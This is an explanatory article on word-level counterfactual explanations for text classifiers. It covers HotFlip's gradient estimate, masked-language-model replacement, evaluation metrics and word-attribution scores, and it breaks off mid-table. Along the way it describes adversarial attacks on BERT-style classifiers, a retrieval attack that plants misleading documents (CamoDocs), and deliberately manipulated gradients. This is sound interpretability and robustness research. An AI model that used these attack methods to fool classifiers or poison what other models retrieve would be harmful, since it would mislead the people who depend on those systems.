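# Word-level counterfactuals for text classifiers: HotFlip and masked-language-model replacement

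## Counterfactual texts and what makes one good

A text classifier is a program that gives each text one label from a fixed set, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Suppose a classifier labels "I liked the movie" positive and "I hated the movie" negative. The second sentence is a counterfactual of the first, meaning a version of the input, with as few changes as possible, that the classifier labels differently. This example comes from *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024). Counterfactuals are appealing because a reader can see from the two sentences that the label depended on the verb, without examining the millions of numbers inside the classifier.

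Two families of methods find counterfactual texts by swapping individual words. HotFlip, introduced by Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues in 2017, uses the classifier's derivatives to estimate how every possible swap would change its output. Masked-language-model replacement uses a language model to propose words that fit the surrounding sentence, then tries them on the classifier. HotFlip and several of the masked-language-model methods began as ways to attack classifiers, so distinguishing between explaining a classifier and fooling one takes some care.

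A counterfactual explains why a model chose one label rather than another, which is a narrower question than why it chose that label. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) phrase this question as "Why p and not q?" in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*. In one of their examples, a model is given a letter and must predict how a woman named Ann will travel. It predicts "by train", and the letter mentions meeting Ann at the train station. To explain why the answer was not "on foot", their method rewrites that passage so that the meeting happens at home and on foot. Explaining why the answer was not "by car" would require a different edit. Methods that only highlight important words show what supports the answer, but not what would have to change to get a different one.

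McAleese and Keane write the task as an optimisation problem:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y'$$

Here $x$ is the original text and $x'$ is a candidate for the changed text. The classifier $f$ maps texts to labels, so $f(x) = y$ is the original label, and $y'$ is the different label that the changed text must get. The distance $d(x, x')$ grows with the amount of change. The solution is the text nearest to $x$ that the classifier labels $y'$.

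A text can have several nearest counterfactuals, as Freiesleben (2020) points out in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*. For example, "I hated the movie" and "I loathed the movie" are equally near if $d$ counts words. Freiesleben also explains why "nearest" matters. Suppose a bank's software rejects a loan applicant who would have been approved with a slightly higher salary. An explanation that changes both the applicant's salary and gender still ends in an approved loan, but it makes gender look like a cause when it had no effect. "I hated the film" has the same defect, since a reader might think that replacing "movie" with "film" helped change the classifier's output.

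Nobody can check every possible text, so working definitions are looser. Pope and Fern (2021), in *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search*, accept any grammatically plausible text that gets a different label and differs from the original in at most a set share of positions (15% in their main comparison). Such methods find a small edit that changes the label, but don't guarantee that it is the smallest.

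### What the classifier works on

Language models split text into tokens, the units they read. BERT, which many of the classifiers in this literature build on, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). Common words are single tokens, and rarer words are split into pieces called subwords. In an example from *Pretraining without Wordpieces* (2022), "lossless" becomes "loss" and "less", with a mark on the second piece to show that it continues a word. A "word-level" method on such a classifier therefore swaps tokens, some of which are only parts of words.

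A token can be represented numerically as a one-hot vector or an embedding. A one-hot vector has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token it represents and 0 everywhere else. An embedding is a much shorter vector of values learned in training, which the rest of the network uses in its computations. The gradient is the rate at which the classifier's score, or its loss (a measure of how wrong the output is), changes with each number in either representation. Because the gradient describes the effect of very small changes, it can only estimate the effect of replacing one word's vector with another's.

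BERT is also the standard example of a masked language model. Devlin and colleagues hid 15% of the tokens in each training sequence and trained the network to predict them from the words on both sides. With an added output layer and a little more training on labelled texts, the same network becomes a classifier. An experiment can therefore use BERT both as the classifier under study and as the source of replacement words.

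Methods also differ in the access they need. A white-box method, such as HotFlip, uses the classifier's weights and gradients, while a black-box method can only submit texts and read the outputs. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) describes a black-box attack that uses a masked language model and the classifier's output probabilities, without access to the classifier's parameters, gradients or training data.

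### Valid, sparse and plausible

A text can satisfy the formula and still be of little use. "I worst the movie" changes one word and may well flip a sentiment classifier, but nobody would write it. McAleese and Keane list three properties of a good counterfactual: validity (the label changes), sparsity (few parts of the input change) and plausibility (the result resembles text the classifier is likely to receive). Others call the last two minimality and fluency. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) adds diversity, for methods that return several counterfactuals for one text.

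The usual measure of validity is the flip rate, the share of inputs for which the method finds a text that changes the label:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[f(x_i') \neq f(x_i)\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the two labels differ and 0 when they agree, and $n$ is the number of inputs. Pope and Fern report the failure rate, which is the share of inputs whose label does not change. When there are more than two labels, as with four news topics, a text can flip to a label the method was not aiming for, and the survey by Wang and colleagues counts a success only when the text reaches the target label. The survey also notes that some studies let people or a second model judge whether the label changed, which does not measure the classifier under study.

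Sparsity can be measured in several ways, which give different values even for a four-word text. "I hated the movie" differs from the original in one of four tokens, or 25%. Levenshtein distance counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Ross and colleagues count these in words and divide by the length of the original, which again gives 0.25. McAleese and Keane subtract the average normalised distance from 1 to get a similarity, so that higher is better. For this pair the similarity is 0.75 in words but about 0.82 in characters, since only three of the seventeen characters change. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many short runs of words two texts share. The swap preserves three of the four single words but only one of the three adjacent pairs, so BLEU penalises an edit in the middle of a sentence more than one at the end.

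Pope and Fern average the share of changed tokens over successful counterfactuals only. This is reasonable, but a method that fails on hard inputs can then appear sparser than one that succeeds on them.

Some recent work compares the meanings of the original and edited texts instead of counting edits. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) turns each text into a single vector and compares the two vectors by cosine similarity, and *Macro* (2026) does much the same across languages. Garg and Ramakrishnan's results give reason for caution about such scores. One variant of their attack, which inserted words as well as replacing them, scored higher on a similarity measure of this kind than plain replacement did, but human readers rated its texts as less natural and recognised the original sentiment less often.

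For plausibility most studies use perplexity, which they usually compute with GPT-2, an older language model that predicts each token from the ones before it:

$$\text{perplexity}(x') = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_{<i})\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the text, and $p(t_i \mid t_{<i})$ is the probability the model assigns to token $t_i$ given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of one in a hundred, the perplexity would be 100. Lower values usually mean more natural text, though perplexity only approximates a reader's judgement. McAleese and Keane report the median because a few garbled outputs can raise the mean a lot. Ross and colleagues use a ratio instead. They mask each token in turn, measure how badly a language model predicts it, and divide the average for the edited text by the average for the original. A value near 1 means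 that the edit left the text about as natural as before.

Ross and colleagues argue that counterfactuals should be plausible because classifiers can behave erratically on text unlike anything people write. A label that flips on gibberish may reflect only this erratic behavior.

The three properties also conflict with each other. Wang and colleagues observe in their survey that requiring smaller changes typically lowers the flip rate, so a single number is weak evidence of which method is better.

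### Counterfactual or attack

Ebrahimi and colleagues first used HotFlip to change single letters in news stories, and readers could still tell what the stories were about. Changing whole words without changing the meaning was harder. As Ebrahimi and colleagues remark, replacing "good" with "bad" in "this was a good movie" reverses the sentence's meaning, so a correct classifier should change its label. The new sentence is a good counterfactual, but it is useless as an attack because the new label is correct.

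An adversarial example changes the classifier's label without changing the true label, as a person would judge it. When swapping words to make such examples, Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a replacement only if it was the same part of speech as the original word and had a similar embedding (cosine similarity above 0.8). They also did not replace very common words such as "the" or swap a word for another form of itself. Under these constraints, with one or two swaps per text, they could produce only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the test reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly.

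One of the 41 examples is both adversarial and counterfactual. A reviewer remarks that "Enigma" is a good name for a film so "deliberately obtuse and unapproachable". Changing "good" to "terrific" flips the classifier's label. The edited text is an adversarial example because the review is just as hostile as before. It also meets the definition of a counterfactual because it is fluent, differs from the original by one word and has a different label.

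The overlap arises because the formula does not include the true label. Freiesleben uses this point to distinguish the two concepts, since an adversarial example must be misclassified but a counterfactual need not be. A classifier that is always correct would still have counterfactuals, because some nearby text would always belong to another class, but it would have no adversarial examples. Similarly, if a classifier wrongly labels a hostile review positive, a one-word change that flips the label to negative produces a counterfactual but not an adversarial example, because the new label is correct.

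Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, draw the line elsewhere. They hold that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent and differ in whether the change means anything to a person. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods of the two kinds are equivalent, and derive limits on how far apart their outputs can be. These results concern the search method and are compatible with Freiesleben's point about what the search finds. The survey by Wang and colleagues sets a stricter standard, that a counterfactual should ideally change the label a person would give as well as the classifier's. That would exclude the "terrific" review, which seems a loss. A classifier that turns positive there is probably responding to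 strong praise regardless of what is being praised, and someone trying to understand the classifier would want to know that.

The true label is also less certain than the definitions suggest. Garg and Ramakrishnan filtered their replacements to keep the meaning of the original, then asked three annotators to judge the sentiment. Across three datasets, the annotators were 6 to 10.5 percentage points less accurate on the altered texts than on the originals, so some of the attacks had probably changed the sentiment for people too. The wording of the question put to annotators also matters. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) warns that people may call two sentences "similar" merely because they differ by a few words, and recommends asking whether the meaning is preserved.

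The meaning-preserving filters hinder anyone who wants counterfactuals. Garg and Ramakrishnan note that BERT may suggest "bad" for the hidden word in "the food was good", and they filter to avoid such reversals. Pope and Fern wanted counterfactuals, so they removed these filters from the attacks they used for comparison.

### Where to edit, and what to write there

Each word swap requires choosing a position to change and a token to put there. With a 30,000-token vocabulary, a ten-token sentence has about 300,000 possible single swaps and roughly 40 billion possible pairs of swaps. Running the classifier on every candidate is feasible only for the shortest edits.

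HotFlip chooses the position and the replacement together. It runs the classifier once and computes one gradient to get an estimate for each of the 300,000 swaps, then picks the swap with the highest estimate. Masked-language-model methods usually choose the position first and then the replacement, a pattern that the survey by Wang and colleagues calls "identify and then generate". Garg and Ramakrishnan delete each token in turn and record how far the probability of the correct label falls. They then mask the token whose deletion caused the largest fall, let BERT propose up to 50 replacements, and try those that pass the filters. For the ten-token sentence, this takes about sixty runs of the classifier before the method moves on to a second position.

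Choosing the position before the replacement can waste attempts, because the ranking measures how much the old word matters without considering what could replace it. An actor's name might strongly affect a classifier's output even though no name that fits the sentence would flip the label, and the method would still try that position first. Masked language models don't require this order. Pope and Fern generate candidates for every position first, then set aside the positions that matter least.

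## How HotFlip scores a word swap with one gradient

In HotFlip, Ebrahimi and colleagues treat a word swap as a step away from the original input and use the gradient to estimate how much that step would raise the classifier's loss. The estimate takes little compute but is often wrong, so it is better for choosing which swaps to try than for deciding which ones work.

### From a swap to two derivatives

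Let $x$ be the text as a sequence of one-hot vectors, and let $a$ be the current token at position $i$. Replacing $a$ with $b$ changes the text from $x$ to $x + v_{i,b}$, where $v_{i,b}$ has $-1$ at entry $a$ of position $i$, $+1$ at entry $b$ of the same position, and 0 everywhere else.

Now let $J(x, y)$ be the loss for label $y$, which is high when the classifier gives $y$ a low probability. A first-order Taylor approximation, which treats the loss as a straight line near $x$, gives the estimated change:

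$$J(x + v_{i,b},\, y) - J(x, y) \;\approx\; \nabla_x J \cdot v_{i,b} \;=\; \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{i,b}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{i,a}}$$

Only two entries of $v_{i,b}$ are nonzero, so the dot product reduces to two terms. The first is the rate at which the loss would rise if a little of token $b$ were present at position $i$, and the second is the same rate for token $a$. The classifier's arithmetic also works on fractions of a token, which real text never contains, so these derivatives exist even for tokens that don't appear in the text.

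One run of the classifier (a forward pass) and one gradient computation (a backward pass) produce all the derivatives at once. HotFlip then takes a single maximum:

$$(i^*, b^*) = \arg\max_{i,\,b} \left[ \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{i,b}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{i,a_i}} \right]$$

where $a_i$ is the token now at position $i$. Because the maximum covers every pair of position and token, it picks the place and the new word together.

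Most code uses an equivalent formula based on embeddings. A network can get a token's embedding by multiplying its one-hot vector by the embedding matrix, which has one row per token. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, point out that looking up a row by its number has no derivative, whereas this multiplication does. By the chain rule, the derivative for token $b$ at position $i$ is $e_b \cdot g_i$, where $e_b$ is the embedding of $b$ and $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position $i$. The estimate becomes

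$$\Delta_{i,b} \approx (e_b - e_{a_i}) \cdot g_i$$

The difference $e_b - e_{a_i}$ is the vector from the old token's embedding to the new one's, and $g_i$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If the vector points at least partly in that direction, the swap's estimate is higher when the vector is longer or more closely aligned with $g_i$.

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, use this version to attack translation systems. Multiplying the embedding matrix by the gradients gives $e_b \cdot g_i$ for every token at every position, and they note that this takes no more computation than the step in which a translation model scores its whole vocabulary. At a single position, the term $e_{a_i} \cdot g_i$ is the same for all candidates, so it can't affect their order. *CamoDocs* (2026), which describes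 an attack that plants misleading documents for a language model to retrieve, drops the term for this reason, but a search that compares positions has to keep it.

### Away from one label or towards another

Ebrahimi and colleagues wanted the classifier to make mistakes, so they raised the loss for the true label. When the goal is to explain a classifier's prediction, $y$ should be the label it predicted, even if that label is wrong. *AllenNLP Interpret* (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019) describes an open-source toolkit that uses the model's own prediction as the label when computing the loss.

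Raising that loss is the untargeted use of HotFlip, which accepts any other label. When the question is why the classifier did not choose one particular label, the targeted use computes the loss for that label and looks for the swap that lowers it most:

$$(i^*, b^*) = \arg\min_{i,\,b} \; (e_b - e_{a_i}) \cdot \nabla_{e_i} J(x, y')$$

Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues added this option to their toolkit and say it answers the "almost counterfactual question" of which words to swap to get a specific prediction.

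With only two labels, both uses rank the swaps in the same order. Suppose the classifier gives each text a score $s$, the log-odds of "positive" (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "positive" to that of "negative"). The loss for "negative" is then $\log(1 + e^s)$, and its gradient is the gradient of $s$ multiplied by the probability of "positive". That probability is the same for every candidate swap, so it scales the estimates without changing their order. A two-label search can therefore use the gradient of the score directly.

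### "The plot was dull"

In this invented example, each embedding has two numbers, while real ones have hundreds. A sentiment classifier gives "The plot was dull" a score of −2.0, and any score above 0 means "positive". The gradient of the score is (1.5, 0.5) at "dull" and (0.3, −0.2) at "plot". To keep the arithmetic short, only these two positions may change.

The embeddings are (−1.0, 0.2) for "dull", (0.1, 0.4) for "plot", (0.9, 0.3) for "bright" and (1.2, 0.0) for "superb". The vocabulary also contains a fragment, "##gem", with the embedding (1.4, 0.9). The two hash signs show that it continues the word before it.

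For "bright" in place of "dull", the jump is (0.9 − (−1.0), 0.3 − 0.2) = (1.9, 0.1). Its dot product with the gradient is 1.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 2.90, so HotFlip expects the score to rise from −2.0 to 0.90. The same calculation for the other two candidates, followed by a real forward pass for each, gives this table:

| Replacement for "dull" | Estimated gain | Estimated score | Real score | Real label |
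|---|---|---|---|---|
| bright | 2.90 | 0.90 | 0.6 | positive |
| superb | 3.20 | 1.20 | 1.1 | positive |
| ##gem | 3.95 | 1.95 | −0.3 | negative |

At "plot", the best candidate is "superb", with an estimated gain of only 0.41. The highest-scoring swap across both positions therefore replaces "dull" with the fragment, and it fails to flip the label. Both ordinary words would have flipped it. Testing the top two candidates instead of relying on the first would have found "The plot was superb" with one more forward pass.

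### Why the estimate errs

The Taylor approximation leaves out the curvature of the score. With the next term included, the change is

$$s(x+v) - s(x) = \nabla s \cdot v + \tfrac{1}{2}\, v^{\top} H v + \dots$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which records how the slope itself changes. When a step is tiny, the second term is negligible. A swap is not a tiny step, because there are no tokens between "dull" and "superb" at which to stop and measure the slope again. If the curvature stays about the same, doubling the length of the jump makes the second term four times as large.

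The error in the estimate depends on the length of the jump and also on how much the score bends along it. The jumps to "bright", "superb" and "##gem" are about 1.9, 2.2 and 2.5 long, and their estimates are too high by 0.3, 0.1 and 2.25 respectively. The jump to "superb" is longer than the jump to "bright" but has a smaller error because the score bends less along that path. If a classifier only added up a fixed contribution from each embedding, the score would not bend and the estimate would be exact.

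The loss is also nonlinear, even where the score is linear. If the scores in the example are log-odds, the gradient of the loss predicts that "superb" will raise the loss for "negative" by about 0.38, but the actual rise is about 1.26. The loss still ranks the candidates in the same order as the score, but the size of the estimate is a poor guide to whether the label will flip.

Words also affect one another. The gradient at "dull" describes the classifier's response with the original words in place, but a new word may interact differently with its neighbours. For example, "The plot was bright" and "The plot wasn't dull" are both more positive than "The plot was dull", so each swap would probably get a positive estimate. Adding the two estimates predicts an even more positive text, but making both swaps produces the negative sentence "The plot wasn't bright". HotFlip's own search helps with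 this case by recomputing the gradient after the first swap. It can still miss a pair of changes that work only together, and *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) gives double negatives as an example of what a one-step-at-a-time search would overlook.

Choosing the token with the highest estimated score makes the error worse. Among 30,000 tokens, some estimates will be far too high by chance, and those tokens tend to rank at the top. The chosen token's score is therefore more likely to be an overestimate than a typical candidate's.

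Cardoso and colleagues measured this noise while searching for prompts that strongly activate a single learned feature inside Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. One method they study, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, uses HotFlip's estimate to shortlist tokens, then tests a random sample of them. For 50 features, they tried swaps from the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates and recorded which ones increased the activation. The helpful swaps were spread almost evenly across the shortlist's ranks, although the largest improvements clustered near the top. When they drew tokens from the whole vocabulary instead, better-ranked tokens helped more often, but many useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting marks, ranked near the bottom. A sentiment classifier may behave differently, but these results suggest that the estimate is reasonable for narrowing down a vocabulary and poor for choosing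 within the shortlist.

The usual remedy is to test several candidates with real forward passes. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, take the 50 tokens with the best estimates at each position, compute the true loss for each and keep the best. They report that testing at least about 10 candidates was critical for strong results. Testing 50 adds 50 forward passes per position, 600 times fewer than testing every token in a 30,000-token vocabulary.

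Another remedy is to allow only replacements that are close to the original word in embedding space. Michel and colleagues used the ten nearest neighbours, partly to preserve the meaning and partly because the first-order assumption is more likely to hold over short distances. The restriction also weakened the attacks, which lowered a measure of translation quality by 15% to 21%, depending on the languages and the model, compared with 24% to 27% without it. The tradeoff is probably worse for counterfactuals, since a near neighbour of "dull" may well be a synonym.

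In all these cases the gradient accurately describes the classifier close to the input. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (Wang, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020) shows that a developer can make it misleading on purpose. They trained a second network to have large gradients on stop words (very common words such as "the") but to give every label about the same probability, then merged it with a BERT sentiment classifier. The merged classifier agreed with the original on 99% of predictions because the second network barely affected the output, but its gradients came almost entirely from that network. When HotFlip was applied to the merged classifier on "a solid examination of the male midlife crisis", it changed irrelevant stop words. This is possible because a function can be very steep at a point and still hardly change overall if it rises and falls over tiny distances. Forward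 passes would expose the useless swaps, but they can't restore good candidates that the gradient left off the shortlist.

### The original experiments

Ebrahimi and colleagues designed HotFlip for classifiers that read text one character at a time. Their main test used AG's News, which has 120,000 training stories and 7,600 test stories in four categories: world, sports, business, and science and technology. They allowed HotFlip to change up to 10% of the characters in a story. On average it changed 4.18% to make the classifier choose a wrong label with a confidence of at least 0.5. Even when they required a confidence of 0.9, it succeeded on more than 90% of the stories. In one story about South Africa's Soweto township, replacing "mood" with "mooP" changed the classifier's label from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence.

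The character version can also insert and delete letters. Inserting a letter shifts the word's later letters one place to the right, so HotFlip treats the insertion as a series of swaps and adds up their estimates. It then divides by $\sqrt{2N}$, the length of the combined swap vector for $N$ swaps, because otherwise the sum would favor edits near the start of long words. About 80% of the chosen edits were plain swaps.

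Human annotators classified the altered stories almost as accurately as the clean ones, with median accuracies of 85.71% and 87.49% across 600 stories, half of them altered. Ebrahimi and colleagues blocked any edit that produced another word in the vocabulary, so most edits looked like typing errors. These edits still misled the classifier, because it built each word's vector from its spelling. When "local" became "loral", for instance, the word with the closest vector was "moral".

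For whole words, they attacked a convolutional network trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. Here they needed the constraints described earlier to keep the meaning intact. Choi, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *OutFlip*, write the similarity and part-of-speech rules as conditions on the maximum, and the ban on changing stop words fits the same form:

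$$\max_{i,\,b} \; \Delta_{i,b} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \cos(e_{a_i}, e_b) > 0.8, \quad \text{POS}(a_i) = \text{POS}(b), \quad a_i \notin \text{stop words}$$

POS stands for part of speech. Ebrahimi and colleagues ruled out replacing a stop word or swapping a word for another form of itself, because either change rarely leaves a grammatical sentence.

The low yield of 41 adversarial examples is weak evidence about the gradient estimate, because the filters could also explain it. Few words pass all of them, and those that do are often near-synonyms that should not change the label. The filters also allowed at least one ungrammatical swap. A published example changes "exudes" to "infuses" in a remark that an actor "exudes none of the charm" a film needs.

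### HotFlip without the constraints

Pope and Fern dropped these rules to look for counterfactuals, and they also ran HotFlip on texts that the classifier had labelled wrongly. TextAttack, a library of attacks on text classifiers, skips such texts by default because an attack aims to cause a mistake and the classifier has already made one. For someone debugging a classifier, a small edit that corrects a mistake can be as informative as one that causes a mistake.

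Without the similarity rule, "good" can become "bad". If stop words can also change, the swap can add negation, turning "was" into "wasn't". The candidates at each position grow from a few near-synonyms to the entire vocabulary, which makes it much easier to find a swap that flips the classifier's prediction.

The drawback is that the formula doesn't account for readability. The part-of-speech rule was a crude check on grammar, and without it a fragment such as "##gem" can replace an adjective. In an example from *AllenNLP Interpret*, a positive review ends "I would recommend it to anyone!" HotFlip changes "anyone" to "inadequate", and the label becomes negative. This shows that the classifier responds strongly to "inadequate" even where the word makes no sense, but it is weak evidence of how the classifier treats reviews that people write. Longer jumps also make the estimates less reliable,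 so rechecking them matters more for counterfactuals than it did for the original attack.

Keeping the part-of-speech rule but dropping the similarity rule would allow "dull" to become "superb" and still exclude the fragment. The candidates can also be chosen to test a particular question. Madsen and colleagues object that methods like HotFlip give no control over the direction of the search, and they give the example of a hypothetical classifier that changes its label when "womans' chess club" becomes "mens' chess club". That flip would reveal more than swapping "unpredictable" for "unforeseeable", but if the second swap had the larger effect, a search for the largest effect would pick it. Searching only a list of gendered words for the largest effect would test for the gender flip directly.

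Choi and colleagues use the same formula to create the reverse of an adversarial example, a text whose meaning has changed but whose label has not. They wanted training examples for dialogue systems, which must recognise requests they can't handle. Their method finds the word that matters most to the classifier and ranks the possible replacements by how *little* they are expected to raise the loss. It keeps only words that differ in meaning from the original, with a cosine similarity below 0.3 in the main experiments, then picks one at random and runs the classifier to confirm that the label has not changed.

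### Subwords and ready-made code

The derivation is the same for any kind of token, so in principle it applies to BERT without changes. In practice, Pope and Fern had to write their own version, because the one in TextAttack worked only with classifiers that take whole words or single characters as input. The settings from the original experiments also worked poorly on subwords. Pope and Fern suggest this is because a character has far fewer possible replacements than a token, and they changed the search to handle the larger number.

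When subword tokens are turned back into text after a swap, the model may split that text differently. In the invented example, "The plot was ##gem" becomes "The plot wasgem". The classifier might split "wasgem" into other pieces and give a different score from the −0.3 in the table. Michel and colleagues, who raise this problem for translation models, join the pieces after each attack and split the result again. A counterfactual needs the same step before the final check, because otherwise the label may belong to a sequence of tokens that no typed sentence would produce.

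AllenNLP's implementation chooses the position differently from the original method. According to AllenNLP's documentation, it first finds the token whose gradient has the greatest length, then uses the first-order estimate to choose a replacement for that token. It repeats this until the prediction changes, and never changes the same token twice. A long gradient means the classifier is sensitive to movement in some direction, but there may be no token in that direction. The original method accounts for this by maximizing the estimate over positions and replacements together. AllenNLP's documented procedure also doesn't compare several replacements with real forward passes. After a bad first choice, it keeps that word and moves on to another position, so the final text may have two changes where one would have been enough.

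The code skips punctuation and the control tokens that BERT adds to its input. It also needs a table of embeddings to search, but inside BERT a token's vector depends on the words around it, so "superb" has no single vector. Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues therefore use the last layer at which each token still has a fixed vector. The gradient at that layer still reflects the context because it passes back through all the later layers. For models that build word vectors from spelling, the code computes a table from a list of words, limited by default to 5,000 to save memory.

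The formula is also used outside classifiers. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) uses it to estimate how much each token of an answer contributes to the score from a reward model, a network that rates answers during training. The method compares each token's embedding with an empty stand-in, and needs only one backward pass instead of a forward pass for each token.

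In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) apply HotFlip to a language model's written reasoning to make it less useful to anyone who copies it to train a smaller model. They choose the position and the token together, as Ebrahimi and colleagues did, and make 30 swaps in each piece of reasoning. The effect was limited, which they attribute to the small number of swaps. Asking another language model to rewrite the reasoning worked much better.

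## Deciding which words to replace

A masked language model can fill any gap in "The plot was dull", but its predictions don't depend on the sentiment classifier. If "plot" is masked, the model might predict "film" or "food", which fit the sentence but would probably leave the label unchanged. HotFlip gets both the position and the new word from the same gradient, but methods that take their words from a language model usually need a separate score from the classifier to choose the position. This step, called position attribution, scores each token by how much it matters to the classifier's output, and the method then edits the highest-scoring tokens first.

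### Taking words out

The most direct score comes from removing a word and running the classifier again, which is known as leave-one-out:

$$I_i = o_y(x) - o_y(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $o_y$ is the classifier's output for label $y$, and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without word $i$. In Garg and Ramakrishnan's deletion test, the output is the label's probability. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, replace the word with BERT's mask token and use the logit, the raw score that the classifier converts into a probability. For an explanation, $y$ is again the predicted label. This black-box score takes one forward pass per word, plus one for the original text.

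Deleting or masking a word leaves unnatural text, so a large drop in the classifier's score can partly reflect damage to the sentence. Input marginalization reduces this problem by averaging the score over plausible replacements for the word.

Leave-one-out also misses words that duplicate each other. Suppose a classifier's evidence for "negative" is 3 if a review contains "dull", "tedious" or both, and 0 otherwise. In "The plot was dull and tedious", removing either word alone leaves the evidence at 3. Both words therefore score 0, even though together they account for all of the evidence.

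SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, handles this case by removing words in combination. It uses the Shapley value from game theory, which is the average change that word $i$ makes when it joins a subset of the other words:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ words, and $v(S)$ is the classifier's output when only the words in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the words in $S$ come before word $i$. In the example, the first of the two words in each ordering raises the evidence from 0 to 3 and the second adds nothing, so each word gets an average of 1.5.

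SHAP needs only the classifier's outputs, but even a ten-word text has 1,024 subsets of words, so practical versions test a sample of them. Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* that SHAP needs 100 to 1,000 calls per text when the classifier is a large language model.

### Reading scores from inside the classifier

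With access to the gradients, one backward pass can score every token. Ross and colleagues add up the absolute values of the gradient across the $d$ numbers in a token's embedding, which is its L1 norm:

$$I_i = \sum_{k=1}^{d} \left| \frac{\partial z_y}{\partial e_{i,k}} \right|$$

where $z_y$ is the logit for label $y$ and $e_{i,k}$ is the $k$-th number in the embedding at position $i$.

Pope and Fern multiply the gradient by the embedding before taking the squared length:

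$$I_i = \sum_{k=1}^{d} \left( \frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial e_{i,k}}\, e_{i,k} \right)^2$$

$\hat{y}$ is the classifier's output probability. Each product is a linear estimate of how much the output would change if that number were set to zero. Pope and Fern limit changes to 15% of the tokens, so they keep only the nine highest-scoring positions in a 60-token review.

Integrated Gradients replaces the single gradient with an average over many. Betti, Abrate and colleagues (2023), in *Relevance-based Infilling for Natural Language Counterfactuals*, use it to choose which words to mask. The calculation starts from a neutral baseline $b$, such as embeddings of all zeros, and moves in a straight line to the real embeddings $e$:

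$$I_i = \sum_{k=1}^{d} (e_{i,k} - b_{i,k}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial z_y\bigl(b + \alpha(e-b)\bigr)}{\partial e_{i,k}}\, d\alpha$$

All the token scores add up to the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline. Implementations approximate the integral with a sum over a few dozen steps, each of which takes a forward and a backward pass.

Attention weights cost nothing extra, because the classifier computes them anyway. BERT-style classifiers add a special classification token to the text and read the label from its final vector. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2023), in *TIGTEC*, score each token by the attention that the classification token pays to it in the last layer. A layer has several sets of weights, called heads. Averaging over $H$ heads gives

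$$I_i = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{(h)}_{c,i}$$

where $A^{(h)}_{c,i}$ is the weight from the classification token $c$ to token $i$ in head $h$.

| Rule | Used by | Extra passes for ten tokens | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Garg and Ramakrishnan; Li and colleagues | 10 forward | output scores |
| SHAP | Bhan and colleagues, for black-box classifiers | up to 1,024 forward, fewer with sampling | output scores |
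| Gradient norm | Ross and colleagues | 1 backward | gradients |
| Gradient times embedding | Pope and Fern | 1 backward | gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | Betti and colleagues | 50 forward and 50 backward, with 50 steps | gradients |
| Attention | Bhan and colleagues, for white-box classifiers | none | attention weights |

The rules also differ in whether their scores have a sign. Leave-one-out, SHAP and Integrated Gradients give a positive score to a word that supports the label and a negative score to one that works against it. Norms, squares and attention weights are never negative, so they don't separate the two kinds of word. If a classifier labels "superb acting but a dull plot" as negative, a rule that uses one of these unsigned scores may rank "superb" near the top, and replacing it would waste an edit because the word already works against the label.

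### When a nudge and a removal disagree

Because gradients describe tiny changes and leave-one-out describes a word's complete removal, the two can rank words in opposite orders.

In this invented example, each embedding is a single number $e$, and each word adds $3\tanh(e)$ to the sentiment score. The tanh curve is steep near zero and flattens on both sides, so words with very negative embeddings all contribute close to −3. In "The plot was slow and dull", the embedding of "slow" is −0.3, that of "dull" is −2, and the other words have embeddings of 0. The total score is −3.77, so the label is negative. Removing a word sets its embedding to 0.

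| Score | slow | dull |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 2.75 | 0.21 |
| Gradient times embedding, squared | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.87 | 2.89 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | 0.87 | 2.89 |

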